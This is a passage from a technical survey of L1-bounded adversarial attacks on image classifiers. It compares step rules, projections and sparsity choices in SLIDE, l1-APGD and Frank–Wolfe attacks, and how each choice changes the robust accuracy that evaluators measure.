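The exclusion rule does not stop this movement and can start it. Suppose 24 coordinates with slope 1 are all at their limits of 0.5, the next best coordinate has slope 0.5, and the radius is 12. For a linear loss, this is already the best valid picture. The rule excludes all 24 coordinates, so a step of 3.06 goes to the next one. The exact projection lets that coordinate change by its full 0.5 and reduces the change in each of the others by about 0.021, which lowers the loss by 0.25. The following step returns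 one of the better coordinates to its limit but slightly reduces the changes in all the rest, so it recovers only about 0.0004 of the loss. An initial step of 0.02 would have lowered the loss by only about 0.01.

Denser steps with the same exclusion rule can also move away from the best picture in this way. An attack should therefore return the highest-loss picture it found, which may not be the last one.

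### Sparse perturbations and sparse steps

The best perturbation for a linear loss changes only about 25 of 3,072 coordinates, and Croce and Hein expect something similar for real networks. They think the images with the highest loss most likely lie on low-dimensional faces of the valid set, where most coordinates are either unchanged or at a limit. This suggests that L1 attacks don't fail simply because they change few coordinates.

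Shirian and colleagues measured the effective support of successful perturbations, which is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. If k coordinates change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, the effective support is k. For Croce and Hein's attack, the median was 37 on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and 215 on an ImageNet classifier whose images have about 150,000 coordinates. Strong L1 attacks therefore produce sparse perturbations, but these still change far more than one coordinate.

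Shirian and colleagues also show that this much sparsity is often unnecessary. They matched each run behind these figures to a successful attack on the same picture with a low cap on the change to each coordinate. The capped perturbations had nearly the same L1 norm but median effective supports of 90 and 1,770. The uncapped runs succeeded on 99.3% of these CIFAR-10 pictures and 97.0% of the ImageNet ones, so for most pictures both a sparse and a more spread-out perturbation worked.

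The one-coordinate step works poorly because it relies on the starting slope for a large move. Suppose the slope along a coordinate starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.12 for every 0.1 the coordinate moves. The linear approximation predicts that moving the coordinate from 0 to 1 will raise the loss by 0.8, but the slope turns negative two thirds of the way, so the loss rises by only 0.2. If ten coordinates behave like this independently, moving each by 0.1 has the same L1 length and raises the loss by 0.74.

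For any smooth loss, spreading a step over more coordinates reduces the largest possible error of the linear approximation, which is proportional to the squared Euclidean length of the step. A step of L1 length α has squared Euclidean length α² on one coordinate and α²/k when k coordinates share it equally, so SLIDE's 31 coordinates cut the error bound by a factor of 31. The predicted gain falls much less, because it is proportional to the average slope of the coordinates used. The average of the 31 largest slopes is about 77% of the largest if the slopes are independent draws from a normal distribution.

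This argument applies to each step. The final perturbation can still be sparse, because later steps and projections can remove coordinates that turned out to be weak. In Croce and Hein's attack, the first steps change a fifth of all coordinates, while the last ones change about 2ε coordinates on average.

The one-coordinate step can also be a good choice when the radius is small enough for one coordinate to change by the full amount. A linear loss then reaches its maximum when only one coordinate changes, and the slope has to stay roughly constant only over a short distance.

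### The 2019 comparison

Tramèr and Boneh compared the one-coordinate step with SLIDE and a Frank–Wolfe attack by Kang and colleagues on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They ran each attack for up to 1,000 steps and plotted the cross-entropy loss over the course of the attack. They also varied how many coordinates SLIDE changes. With a suitable number, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than either of the other attacks on both datasets.

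Unless the steps are very short, a run of 1,000 steps can fill 25 coordinates many times over. Any gap that remains late in such a run must therefore come mostly from stalling, oscillation or poor local maxima rather than from too few iterations. The comparison does not separate these causes. For instance, if the one-coordinate attack ran without SLIDE's exclusion rule, part of its deficit came from blocked coordinates, which a one-line change would fix.

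A higher loss also does not always mean more misclassified pictures. In Tramèr and Boneh's main evaluation, SLIDE left the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.2% robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could hardly have lowered it. The plots are good evidence that the one-coordinate step is poor at raising the loss, but they do not show how much it would overstate the robustness of a defended model. The step still looks like the correct textbook choice, and at least one attack library later replaced a denser L1 step with it.

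### What the Frank–Wolfe attack did differently

The Frank–Wolfe attack in these plots comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They chose it because they thought it was complicated to project onto the part of the L1 ball inside the box, although Das Gupta and colleagues had published an efficient method in 2010. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) uses the same attack for the same reason.

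Many Frank–Wolfe attacks under L1 move toward a corner of the ball, which at the usual radius is far outside the box. Kang and colleagues avoid this by solving the linear problem over the intersection of the ball and the box. Each iteration sorts the coordinates by gradient magnitude, moves the largest ones to their limits until the radius is used up, and gives the next coordinate whatever remains. Croce and Hein later derived this perturbation as the steepest step. At radius 12, the target in Kang and colleagues' attack changes about 25 coordinates of a random image, so one-coordinate steps cannot explain the attack's poor result.

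Tramèr and Boneh attribute the attack's poor performance to its step size. At iteration t, the attack moves a fraction 1/t of the way to the new target. They think this schedule suits convex functions, but that on a network's loss it puts too much emphasis on the first steps and makes the attack more likely to end in a poor local optimum.

Under this schedule, the attack moves all the way to the first target at t = 1, which discards the random starting point. From then on, the picture is the plain average of all the targets so far. After 50 iterations, the number Kang and colleagues used for evaluation, each target contributes 2%, including the first, which was chosen using the gradient at the random starting point. After 1,000 iterations, the first 100 targets contribute only 10% in total. In long runs, early targets can do lasting harm mainly by leading the attack into a region where later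 gradients keep pointing to similar targets. Such a region is hard to leave because by iteration 100 the picture moves only 1% of the way to each new target.

### Later Frank–Wolfe attacks

If the shrinking step causes the poor performance, Frank–Wolfe attacks with larger late steps should do better. Several papers report good results with such steps, but their attacks also differ in other ways.

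Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, prove that their attack converges to a stationary point with a constant step size, assuming a smooth loss. On ImageNet, under an L-infinity limit, it succeeded on every picture and took 4.8 iterations on average, compared with 8.7 for projected gradient descent. Even a 1/t schedule would still take large steps in runs this short.

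*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends moving a fraction c/(c + k) of the way to the target at iteration k, with c above 1. At k = 100, c = 10 gives a step of 9%, while c = 1 gives 1%. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, replace the fixed schedule with a step size that they either search for at each iteration or calculate from a bound on how fast the gradient changes. They limit the nuclear norm (the L1 norm of a matrix's singular values), so each target is a rank-one matrix, the counterpart of a one-coordinate change. Their attacks reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier's accuracy to nearly zero with about half the L2 distortion of attacks such as projected gradient descent. This result is encouraging for Frank–Wolfe, but limiting the nuclear norm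 produces blur-like changes instead of changes to isolated pixels.

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest gains. Its attack jointly optimises a perturbation, with a limit on each coordinate, and a mask that determines where the perturbation applies. The mask has entries between 0 and 1 and an L1 limit. The step fraction at iteration t is at most 1/√(t + 1), or about 10% at iteration 100, and the attack halves it whenever a step fails to improve the objective. In targeted attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, with a mask limit of 600 coordinates and no effective cap on each change, SAIF succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 91%, 32% and 19% for three other sparse attacks.

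This fits Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, but SAIF has no L1 limit on the perturbation itself, and the comparison does not include an L1 projected gradient attack. The baselines' results were also erratic. The baseline that scored 91% on Inception-v3 scored 0% on ResNet-50 at every setting, which suggests a faulty setup.

One result seems to contradict this explanation. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) used a step size of 2/(k + 2), which still shrinks like 1/k, yet their Frank–Wolfe attack beat projected gradient descent under L1. However, this schedule favours later targets. After 50 iterations, the last target has a weight of 3.9% and the first 0.08%, whereas Kang and colleagues' schedule gives each target 2%.

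The radius matters more here than the schedule. Korotkova and Katrutsa's largest L1 radius on CIFAR-10 was 64/255, about 1/48 of the usual 12, so the attack could change a single coordinate by at most about a quarter of its range. On a ResNet-56 classifier with 94.37% accuracy, ten Frank–Wolfe iterations lowered accuracy to 92.08% and changed fewer than three coordinates on average. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy only to 94.19% and changed about 2,957 coordinates, each by about 1/50 of a brightness level on average.

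So the baseline in this comparison was extremely dense, and the sparse attack did better because the radius was tiny. On a logistic regression model for MNIST at radius 0.5, accuracy was 87.22% after one Frank–Wolfe iteration and 87.21% after three, so the step schedule could hardly matter.

Korotkova and Katrutsa also report a Frank–Wolfe advantage on a vision transformer, but the table row behind that finding is probably a copying error. Its four accuracy figures and average number of changed coordinates are identical to those for ResNet-56. In all the other L1 results for the transformer, accuracy stays between 97.2% and 97.3%.

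Tramèr and Boneh's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. None of these papers runs the same L1 Frank–Wolfe attack at a commonly used radius with different step schedules. Kang and colleagues' attack would suit that test, because replacing 1/t with 1/√t or a line search changes only one line of the algorithm and keeps its targets, starting point and radius the same.

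## Choosing how many coordinates an L1 step changes

Practical L1 attacks change many coordinates per step because the one-coordinate step wastes most of the information in each gradient. Published attacks set the number of coordinates to a fixed share of the image's coordinates, draw it at random, or adjust it during the run. The limits on pixel values also imply a number, but most attacks use a larger one.

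### A fixed share of the coordinates

Tramèr and Boneh designed the Sparse L1 Descent attack, SLIDE, to control the number directly. Each iteration has five parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Ignore every coordinate that is at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the valid range.
3. Find a chosen percentile q of the gradient magnitudes. Replace each gradient entry at or above it with its sign, and set the rest to 0.
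4. Divide this vector by its L1 norm, multiply it by the step length, and add it to the image.
5. Project the result.

On CIFAR-10, SLIDE usually changes 31 coordinates per step, which corresponds to q = 99%. Tramèr and Boneh originally used a step length of 2 at a radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and Croce and Hein rescaled it to the 3.06 mentioned earlier for a radius of 12. Because of the division in part 4, changing q changes how many coordinates share the same total step length. Without the division, each of the 31 coordinates would move by 3.06.

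SLIDE's printed listing omits part 2, which is described only in the text, so code copied from the listing would keep pushing pixels against their limits. The order of parts 2 and 3 also matters. Suppose 20 of the 31 steepest coordinates are blocked. If the program removes them before applying the cut-off, the next steepest coordinates replace them and all 31 still move by 0.1 each. If it removes them afterwards, the remaining 11 share the whole step and move by 0.28 each.

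The listing also starts from the original image. According to Shirian and colleagues, the released design starts instead from random Laplace noise and replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

A percentage doesn't carry over well between image sizes. In an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, the top 1% is 1,505 coordinates. Croce and Hein tuned SLIDE for ImageNet at radius 60 and chose 0.1%, or about 151 coordinates. Shirian and colleagues kept 1% at radius 20, where each coordinate moves by less than one brightness level per step. The best percentage also depends on the classifier. Croce and Hein tried five percentages on 12 CIFAR-10 models, and 1% gave the strongest attack on eight, 3% on three and 0.1% on one.

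### What a step of equal changes maximises

SLIDE is a top-k step with an exclusion rule. The top-k step looks like a rule of thumb, but it exactly solves a slightly different steepest-step problem:

maximise v·g subject to ‖v‖₁ ≤ α and |v_i| ≤ α/k for every i.

The second limit caps the change to each coordinate at α/k. The best step therefore changes the k coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes by α/k each, which uses up the length α. The gain is α times the average of those k magnitudes.

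At k = 1, this is the one-coordinate step. At k = d, every coordinate moves by α/d in the direction of its slope, which is the sign step. Raising k from 1 to d therefore changes the L1 step into the L-infinity step. For the gradient (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0) and α = 1, the gain falls from 0.8 at k = 1 to 0.65 at k = 2 and 0.47 at k = 3. However, each coordinate that moves also moves less as k grows, so the attack relies on each slope over a shorter distance.

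### A number drawn at random

Maini and colleagues draw k at random from the whole numbers between 5 and 20 and move each chosen coordinate by α/k. On CIFAR-10 they use a step length α of 1 at radius 12, so each chosen coordinate moves by 0.05 to 0.2. The attack needs at least 12 iterations to use the whole radius, while SLIDE needs at least four at a step length of 3.06. They run 50 iterations during training and 100 during testing. On MNIST they use a step length of 0.8 at radius 10.

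They report that varying k reduced the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had observed, but they give no measurements that isolate this effect. Tramèr and Boneh also randomise the number of coordinates when they train with SLIDE. They draw q between 80% and 99.5%, which gives 15 to 614 coordinates on CIFAR-10.

Maini and colleagues use a slightly different exclusion rule from SLIDE's, allowing only coordinates that keep the picture within the valid range. Read literally, this rule excludes a coordinate at 0.95 when the step would raise it by 0.1, although it could still rise by 0.05. A later draw of k = 20 would make the step small enough to include it. SLIDE accepts this coordinate at once, and clipping or projection then removes the excess.

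### Filling each coordinate up to its limit

Croce and Hein derive the number from the pixel limits instead. Their problem is

maximise δ·g subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

As in the projection, γ_i is the distance from coordinate i to its pixel limit, but here it is measured in the direction that raises the loss. Moving any coordinate by one unit uses the same amount of the radius, so the attack should move the coordinates with the largest slopes first. The solution is therefore the perturbation described earlier, which moves coordinates to their limits in decreasing order of slope size until it has used up the radius.

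No allowed perturbation raises the predicted loss more than one with the filled form. Suppose a perturbation leaves room on a coordinate with slope 0.8 but uses some of the radius on one with slope 0.5. Shifting an amount t from the second to the first raises the predicted loss by 0.3t. Similar shifts can improve any perturbation that lacks the filled form, unless it differs only in how it divides the radius among coordinates with equal slopes. The printed statement of the result orders the slopes from smallest to largest, but the proof uses the correct order, from largest to smallest.

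Let x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), g = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0) and ε = 0.5. The first coordinate has the largest slope but can rise by only 0.1. The second has the next largest slope and can fall by 0.5, but only 0.4 of the radius remains. The steepest step is therefore (0.1, −0.4, 0, 0). The table compares it with top-k steps of the same length.

| Step of length 0.5 | Perturbation after clipping | Predicted gain |
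|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.08 |
| Two equal changes | (0.1, −0.25, 0, 0) | 0.205 |
| Three equal changes | (0.1, −0.167, 0.167, 0) | 0.18 |
| Filling in order of slope | (0.1, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.28 |

The same rule works for a shorter step from a later image, with ε replaced by the step length and the room measured from the current image. Blocked coordinates then have no room, so the rule excludes them, as SLIDE does. A coordinate at 0.97 moves up by only 0.03, and the rest of the step goes to other coordinates instead of being clipped away. The projection still has to enforce the limit on the total perturbation.

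### The expected number of filled coordinates

For a uniformly random image, one can calculate how many coordinates this rule changes. If the gradient does not depend on the image, each coordinate's room is a random number between 0 and 1. The rule stops when these numbers add up to at least ε. They average 0.5, so reaching 12 takes about 24 of them. The last one overshoots by one third on average, which adds another two thirds of a coordinate:

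2 × (12 + 1/3) ≈ 24.7.

Croce and Hein obtain the same value from the exact distribution of a sum of uniform random numbers, and prove a simpler lower bound of 18.5. Real images can give a different value. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, as in the background of most handwritten digits, a coordinate that can move has room to change by 1, and the rule changes only 12 coordinates.

The expected number depends on the radius and hardly on the image size. At ImageNet's radius of 60 it is about 121. The preferred settings for SLIDE are close to the expected numbers, at 151 coordinates on ImageNet and 31 on CIFAR-10, where the expected number is 25. I would not read much into this, because the shares that Croce and Hein compared on CIFAR-10 were about a factor of three apart.

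They say that the calculation justifies the denser steps of earlier attacks "at least partially". The qualification matters because the figure of 24.7 applies only to a step as long as the radius. The same calculation gives about 6.8 coordinates for SLIDE's step length of 3.06 and 2.7 for Maini and colleagues' step length of 1. Both attacks therefore change several times as many coordinates as the pixel limits require. They also change each one much less than the filling rule does, which moves most of its coordinates all the way to their limits.

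The curvature of the loss provides a better argument for the remaining density. If L bounds how fast the gradient changes, subtracting (L/2)‖v‖₂² from v·g gives a cautious estimate of a step's gain. Without the pixel limits, the step of L1 length at most α that maximises this estimate is

v_i = sign(g_i) · max(0, |g_i| − τ)/L,

where τ is zero if the step is already short enough, and otherwise makes its length α. This is soft thresholding again, now applied to the gradient. With g = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0) and α = 0.5, the best step is (0.5, 0, 0, 0) for L = 0.5, (0.325, −0.175, 0, 0) for L = 2, and (0.2, −0.125, 0.025, 0) for L = 4. The more the loss curves, the more coordinates the step should use. An attacker does not know L in advance, so this argument explains why the best number varies between models but does not supply it.

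Measured perturbations also spread over more coordinates than the filling rule predicts. Shirian and colleagues measured uncapped perturbations with L1 norms of at most 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and found median effective supports of 37 and 215. At those norms, the rule would change only about 8.7 and 41 coordinates of a random image. Some of the excess may be movement that a longer search would have removed, but these perturbations did fool the classifiers.

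### A number that adapts during the run

Croce and Hein do not use the filling rule as their step. Their attack, l1-APGD (APGD stands for automatic projected gradient descent), takes top-k steps and projects exactly. It starts with many coordinates to make fast progress, then reduces the number to refine the result. It adjusts k and the step length η at regular checkpoints, 4% of the iteration budget apart, which means every four iterations in a run of 100:

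```
k    = 0.2 * d
eta  = eps
z    = starting image
best = z
repeat N times:
    at each checkpoint:
        k_old = k
        k = (number of coordinates changed in best) / 1.5
        if k >= 0.95 * k_old:
            eta = max(eta / 1.5, eps / 10)
        else:
            eta = eps
            z = best
    g = gradient of the loss at z
    z = project(z + eta * topk_sign(g, k) / k)
    if loss(z) > loss(best): best = z
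return best
```

Here topk_sign keeps the signs of the k largest gradient entries and sets the rest to 0, and best is the image with the highest loss so far. A program also has to round k to a whole number and keep it at 1 or more.

On a CIFAR-10 image, the first steps change 614 coordinates by about 0.02 each, or five brightness levels. Suppose that at the first checkpoint the best image differs from the original in 600 coordinates. The new k is 400, which is 65% of the old value, so the step length stays at 12 and the attack restarts from the best image rather than from a new random point.

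When a step is as long as the radius, the projection can easily return changed coordinates to their original values. Suppose the 600 coordinates have each changed by 0.02, which uses the whole radius of 12, and the next step adds 0.03 to 400 of them. If we ignore the box, the projection has to remove 12 in total, so it subtracts 0.02 from each of the 600, and the 200 that the step didn't change return to their original values. If the step had length 1.2, the projection would subtract only 0.002 from each, and all 600 would remain changed.

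The attack shortens its steps once the number of changed coordinates stops falling. If no image has improved on the best one since the previous checkpoint, that number has not changed, and neither has k. The step length then falls from 12 to 8, and at later checkpoints to 5.3, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 and finally 1.2. It returns to 12 if k drops by more than 5% in the meantime. Croce and Hein reason that sparser steps can reach parts of the valid set that denser ones did not, so the attack should search again with large steps.

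If the best image always changes as many coordinates as the latest steps do, k takes eight checkpoints to fall from 614 to about 25. Eight checkpoints take 32 iterations in a run of 100. In a run of 10, every iteration is a checkpoint, so the same reduction would take eight of the 10 iterations. This may be why Croce and Hein start with 5% of the coordinates, or 154, when they use 10 iterations for training.

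### Searching larger sets first

The stronger version of l1-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. For CIFAR-10, where ε is usually 12, the radii are 36, 24 and 12. Every phase also keeps the image within the pixel limits. After each of the first two phases, the attack projects its best image onto the next, smaller set and continues from there.

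Croce and Hein expect the highest loss on low-dimensional faces, which an attack may need many iterations to find. These faces lie strictly inside any larger L1 ball, so an attack that uses a larger ball can increase one coordinate there without shrinking the others. It can then try many promising coordinates before it has to choose between them. Under the filling rule, a step as long as the radius would change about 73 coordinates of a random image at radius 36, 49 at radius 24 and 25 at radius 12.

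The projection between phases determines which coordinates stay changed. It removes the smallest changes, which are not necessarily the least useful, so the next phase has to restore any useful changes it removed. Images from the first two phases usually exceed the allowed radius, so an evaluator can count a success only once the image is inside the final valid set.

### Blocked coordinates and the exact projection

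The step formula of l1-APGD does not exclude blocked coordinates. These take up part of the step without moving, but including them has a benefit when the projection is exact.

In the earlier example of 24 coordinates at their limits of 0.5, the exclusion rule moved the attack away from the best valid image. A top-25 step of length 3.06 instead adds 0.122 to those 24 coordinates and the next best one. The threshold that brings the norm back to 12 is also 0.122, so the projection returns the 24 coordinates from 0.622 to 0.5 and the new one to 0, and the image does not change.

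The drawback appears when part of the radius is unused. If the best image changes 18 coordinates by 0.5 each, the most their limits allow, the perturbation's norm is 9 and the attack sets k to 12. If the 12 steepest coordinates are all blocked, the attack makes no progress, even though changing other coordinates could still add 3 to the norm. Starting with hundreds of coordinates and steps of length 12 should make this rare, because the perturbation normally reaches the radius early. The one-coordinate step lacks this protection, so the exclusion rule matters more for it.

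### Derived parts and chosen constants

The geometry of the valid set determines less of l1-APGD than the derivation might suggest.

| Part of the attack | What the geometry gives | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | A unique nearest valid image | Computes it exactly |
| Order of coordinates | Largest slopes first | Uses the k largest slopes |
| Size of each change | Up to the coordinate's limit | Equal changes |
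| Number of coordinates | About 25 for a full-length step on a random image | 614 at first, then two thirds of the number changed in the best image |
| Step length | No particular value | 12, falling to no less than 1.2 |
| Phases | Sparse high-loss images lie inside larger balls | Radii of 36, 24 and 12 with 30%, 30% and 40% of the iterations |

The values 20%, 1.5, 0.95 and 4% are heuristics, as are the radii and lengths of the phases. Croce and Hein compare the attack with and without the phases but report no separate tests of the other constants. As noted earlier, the final steps changed about 2ε coordinates on average. The algorithm does not force this result, so it is some evidence that the adaptive rule finds a suitable number, although the number varied between models.

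### Step rules from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly changes how an attack distributes a given L1 length, and it is still unclear how many coordinates a step should change. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested three variants of the Frank–Wolfe method, all of which still pick one coordinate at a time. The momentum variant averages past gradients before choosing the coordinate, which should reduce switching between coordinates whose gradients are nearly equal in size. The other two treat the perturbation as a weighted average of corners of the L1 ball, each of which puts the whole radius on one coordinate. The away-step variant can reduce the weight of the worst corner in use, and the pairwise variant moves weight directly from the worst corner to the best one.

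The pairwise rule addresses a weakness of the one-coordinate step, which is that projection can shrink useful coordinates. Suppose the radius is 1, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the slopes are (0.8, 0.1, 0.5). Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate and projecting shrinks all three by 0.033, for a net gain of 0.033. Moving 0.1 from the second coordinate to the first gains 0.07, because it leaves the useful third coordinate unchanged.

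Korotkova and Katrutsa's experiments give little evidence on whether this helps in practice. They report no accuracy figures for the pairwise attack, only an example image. The momentum and away-step attacks came within 0.05 percentage points of the plain method on ResNet-56 after ten iterations at the largest radius. Even that radius was so small that the perturbations changed very few coordinates, leaving little to redistribute.

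Another option is to choose a norm between L1 and L2 instead of choosing k. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use a Frank–Wolfe attack by Boreiko and colleagues that finds the steepest step over the Lp ball and the box for any p above 1. The solution is

δ_i = sign(g_i) · min(γ_i, (|g_i|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1))),

where μ makes the Lp norm equal to the radius, provided the box allows a perturbation that large. The formula printed in their paper omits the exponent 1/(p − 1), which makes it correct only for p = 2. For the image and gradient in the filling example, with a radius of 0.5 in each norm, the steps are:

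| p | Steepest step | Its L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | (0.1, −0.402, 0.000, 0) | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | (0.1, −0.467, 0.019, 0) | 0.59 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.480, 0.096, 0) | 0.68 |

As p falls towards 1, the step approaches the one given by the filling rule. Duhme and colleagues use p = 1.01 as a substitute for L1 because smaller values cause numerical instability. This instability is unsurprising, since the exponent is already 100 at p = 1.01.

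They varied p between 1 and 2 and set each radius so that the classifier kept a third of its normal accuracy. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse perturbations and smooth ones, which blurring changes little. This result is about how perturbations look when they lower accuracy equally, so it doesn't show that an attacker with an L1 limit should take L1.4 steps. A perturbation that meets an L1.4 limit can also exceed an L1 limit of the same size.

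A cap on each coordinate's change also sets the minimum number of coordinates an attack must change to use the whole L1 radius. With a radius of 4 and a cap of 16/255, that minimum is 64. Shirian and colleagues compared SLIDE and l1-APGD on six combinations of standard model and dataset. In all six, the tightest cap that preserved 95% of SLIDE's success was two to four times as large as the corresponding cap for l1-APGD.

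The adaptive k may explain part of this difference. When a cap spreads the best perturbation over more coordinates, l1-APGD raises k, while SLIDE still changes 1% of coordinates per step. This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where the 4/255 cap chosen for l1-APGD requires at least 1,275 coordinates and SLIDE already changes 1,505 per step. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of k, because the attacks use different step-length rules and SLIDE's uncapped runs used its original projection.

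Shirian and colleagues also describe an attack that two of them published in 2026. It uses the gradient at the original image to estimate how sensitive each coordinate is, then gives more weight to the more sensitive coordinates when distributing the perturbation, subject to an L1 limit and a cap on each coordinate. The weights stay fixed, so they can become outdated as the image and its gradient change, whereas SLIDE and l1-APGD choose their coordinates again at every iteration.

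## How much the L1 choices change measured robustness

With the same number of iterations, l1-APGD usually leaves a model's robust accuracy about five points lower than SLIDE does. Most of the evidence comes from Croce and Hein (2021), who attacked 12 CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images at radius 12, with 100 iterations per run. Other groups had built five of the models to resist L-infinity attacks, three to resist L2 attacks and three to resist attacks in all three norms. Croce and Hein trained the twelfth on L1 attacks. The table shows six of the models, each named after the first author of the group that built it.

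| Model | Built to resist | Accuracy without attack | SLIDE | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce | L1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| Madaan | All three norms | 82.0% | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| Augustin | L2 | 91.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| Rice | L2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Carmon | L-infinity | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Xiao | L-infinity | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% |

l1-APGD was the stronger attack on 11 of the 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 points and by 5.6 on average. More computation did not close the gap. When Croce and Hein gave SLIDE ten restarts and counted an image as robust only if it survived all ten, SLIDE still left higher robust accuracy on those 11 models than a single run of l1-APGD.

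The exception is Xiao's model, whose activation function keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. This masks the gradients, so an attack that uses the gradient better is not necessarily stronger.

The gap varies with the radius and the dataset. Croce and Hein tested four of the models at radius 16, and the gap widened on all four. On their own model, it grew from 5.3 to 8.5 points. The gap was 3.1 and 1.5 points on two CIFAR-100 models, and 1.1 and 5.2 points on two ImageNet models at radius 60.

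### The effect of the projection

SLIDE used project-then-clip and a fixed number of coordinates, while l1-APGD used the exact projection, an adaptive number of coordinates and the larger starting radii. The table compares only the complete attacks, so the five-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection by running three attacks (SLIDE, Maini and colleagues' attack, and l1-APGD) with each projection on two models, their own and Rice's. They reported the results only as curves. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. It helped the two older attacks slightly and l1-APGD a great deal, and the differences were larger on Rice's model.

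The attacks' step lengths probably explain why l1-APGD gained most from the exact projection. Once the perturbation has reached the radius, project-then-clip can leave at most one step's length of the radius unused. That is at most 1 for Maini and colleagues' attack and 3.06 for SLIDE, but up to 12 for l1-APGD. Adding the exact projection to an attack with short steps should therefore bring a small improvement.

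The projection also matters for Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to misclassification. Its L-infinity and L2 versions generate points on the surface of the norm ball and clip them to the pixel range. Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly for L1. They instead made each candidate perturbation three times as large and projected it exactly onto the valid set, which produced sparser and more effective perturbations.

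### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

The number of coordinates changed per step can affect measured robustness far more than the projection does. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five settings, each changing a fixed share of the 3,072 coordinates per step, and kept the total step length at 3.06. The table gives robust accuracy after one run, with the number of coordinates in brackets.

| Model | 0.1% (3) | 0.3% (9) | 1% (31) | 3% (92) | 10% (307) | l1-APGD |
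|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Maini, averaged loss | 71.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 64.7% | 50.4% |
| Augustin | 60.9% | 53.0% | 48.8% | 59.3% | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Rice | 47.0% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| Carmon | 41.4% | 29.9% | 19.7% | 24.2% | 64.4% | 13.1% |
| Xiao | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

Changing 10% of the coordinates per step instead of 1% raises measured robust accuracy on Carmon's model by 45 points. The first column gives a rough idea of how the one-coordinate step would perform against a defended model, which Tramèr and Boneh's loss curves did not show. With three coordinates per step, each has a nominal step of 1.02, more than the whole pixel range, and measured robust accuracy on Carmon's model is 22 points higher than with 31 coordinates. Using a single coordinate would presumably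 weaken the attack further.

Finding the right number of coordinates for each model seems to explain only a small part of the adaptive rule's advantage. If an evaluator picked the best of the five shares separately for each model, SLIDE's average deficit on the 11 models where l1-APGD was stronger would shrink only from 5.6 to 5.1 points. Finer tuning might recover a little more, but most of l1-APGD's advantage must have other causes, such as changing the number during the run, adapting it to each image, or other differences between the attacks.

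The adaptive rule also works well with few iterations. On the two models that Croce and Hein plotted, 25 iterations of the l1-APGD version that stays at radius 12 throughout beat 100 iterations of either older attack. The older attacks improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

Starting at the larger radii further improved results on the same two models, within the same total of 100 iterations. A few iterations at the final radius were enough to outperform the other attacks. Croce and Hein again give curves but no numbers, so the size of the gain on the other ten models is unknown.

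### Attacks built on other principles

Four of the competing attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. An evaluator can then count how many of these perturbations have an L1 norm of at most 12.

- EAD, the elastic-net attack, minimises a weighted sum of a misclassification loss, the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm, and applies soft thresholding at each iteration.
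- The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to a wrong class and follows the boundary between classes towards the original image.
- ALMA minimises the size of the perturbation while adjusting a penalty for images that the classifier still gets right.
- FAB treats the boundary between classes as flat near the current image, projects onto it, and biases each step towards the original.

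Croce and Hein gave each attack 100 iterations, except EAD, which they ran with its default of nine searches of 100 iterations each. The last column shows the time for 1,000 images on a small CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Croce | Augustin | Rice | Carmon | Xiao | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 61.3% | 37.1% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 41.4% | 27 s |
| Brendel and Bethge | 62.4% | 42.1% | 35.2% | 18.7% | 72.6% | 149 s |
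| EAD | 64.6% | 48.9% | 37.7% | 25.1% | 44.9% | 105 s |
| ALMA | 65.0% | 50.7% | 45.2% | 18.4% | 74.5% | 25 s |
| FAB | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.0% | 31.1% | 78.9% | 32 s |

SLIDE took 25 seconds, so the exact projection and the adaptive rule add little to the running time. Part of l1-APGD's lead in this test arises because it uses all its iterations on one radius, while the other four attacks produce results for every radius at once.

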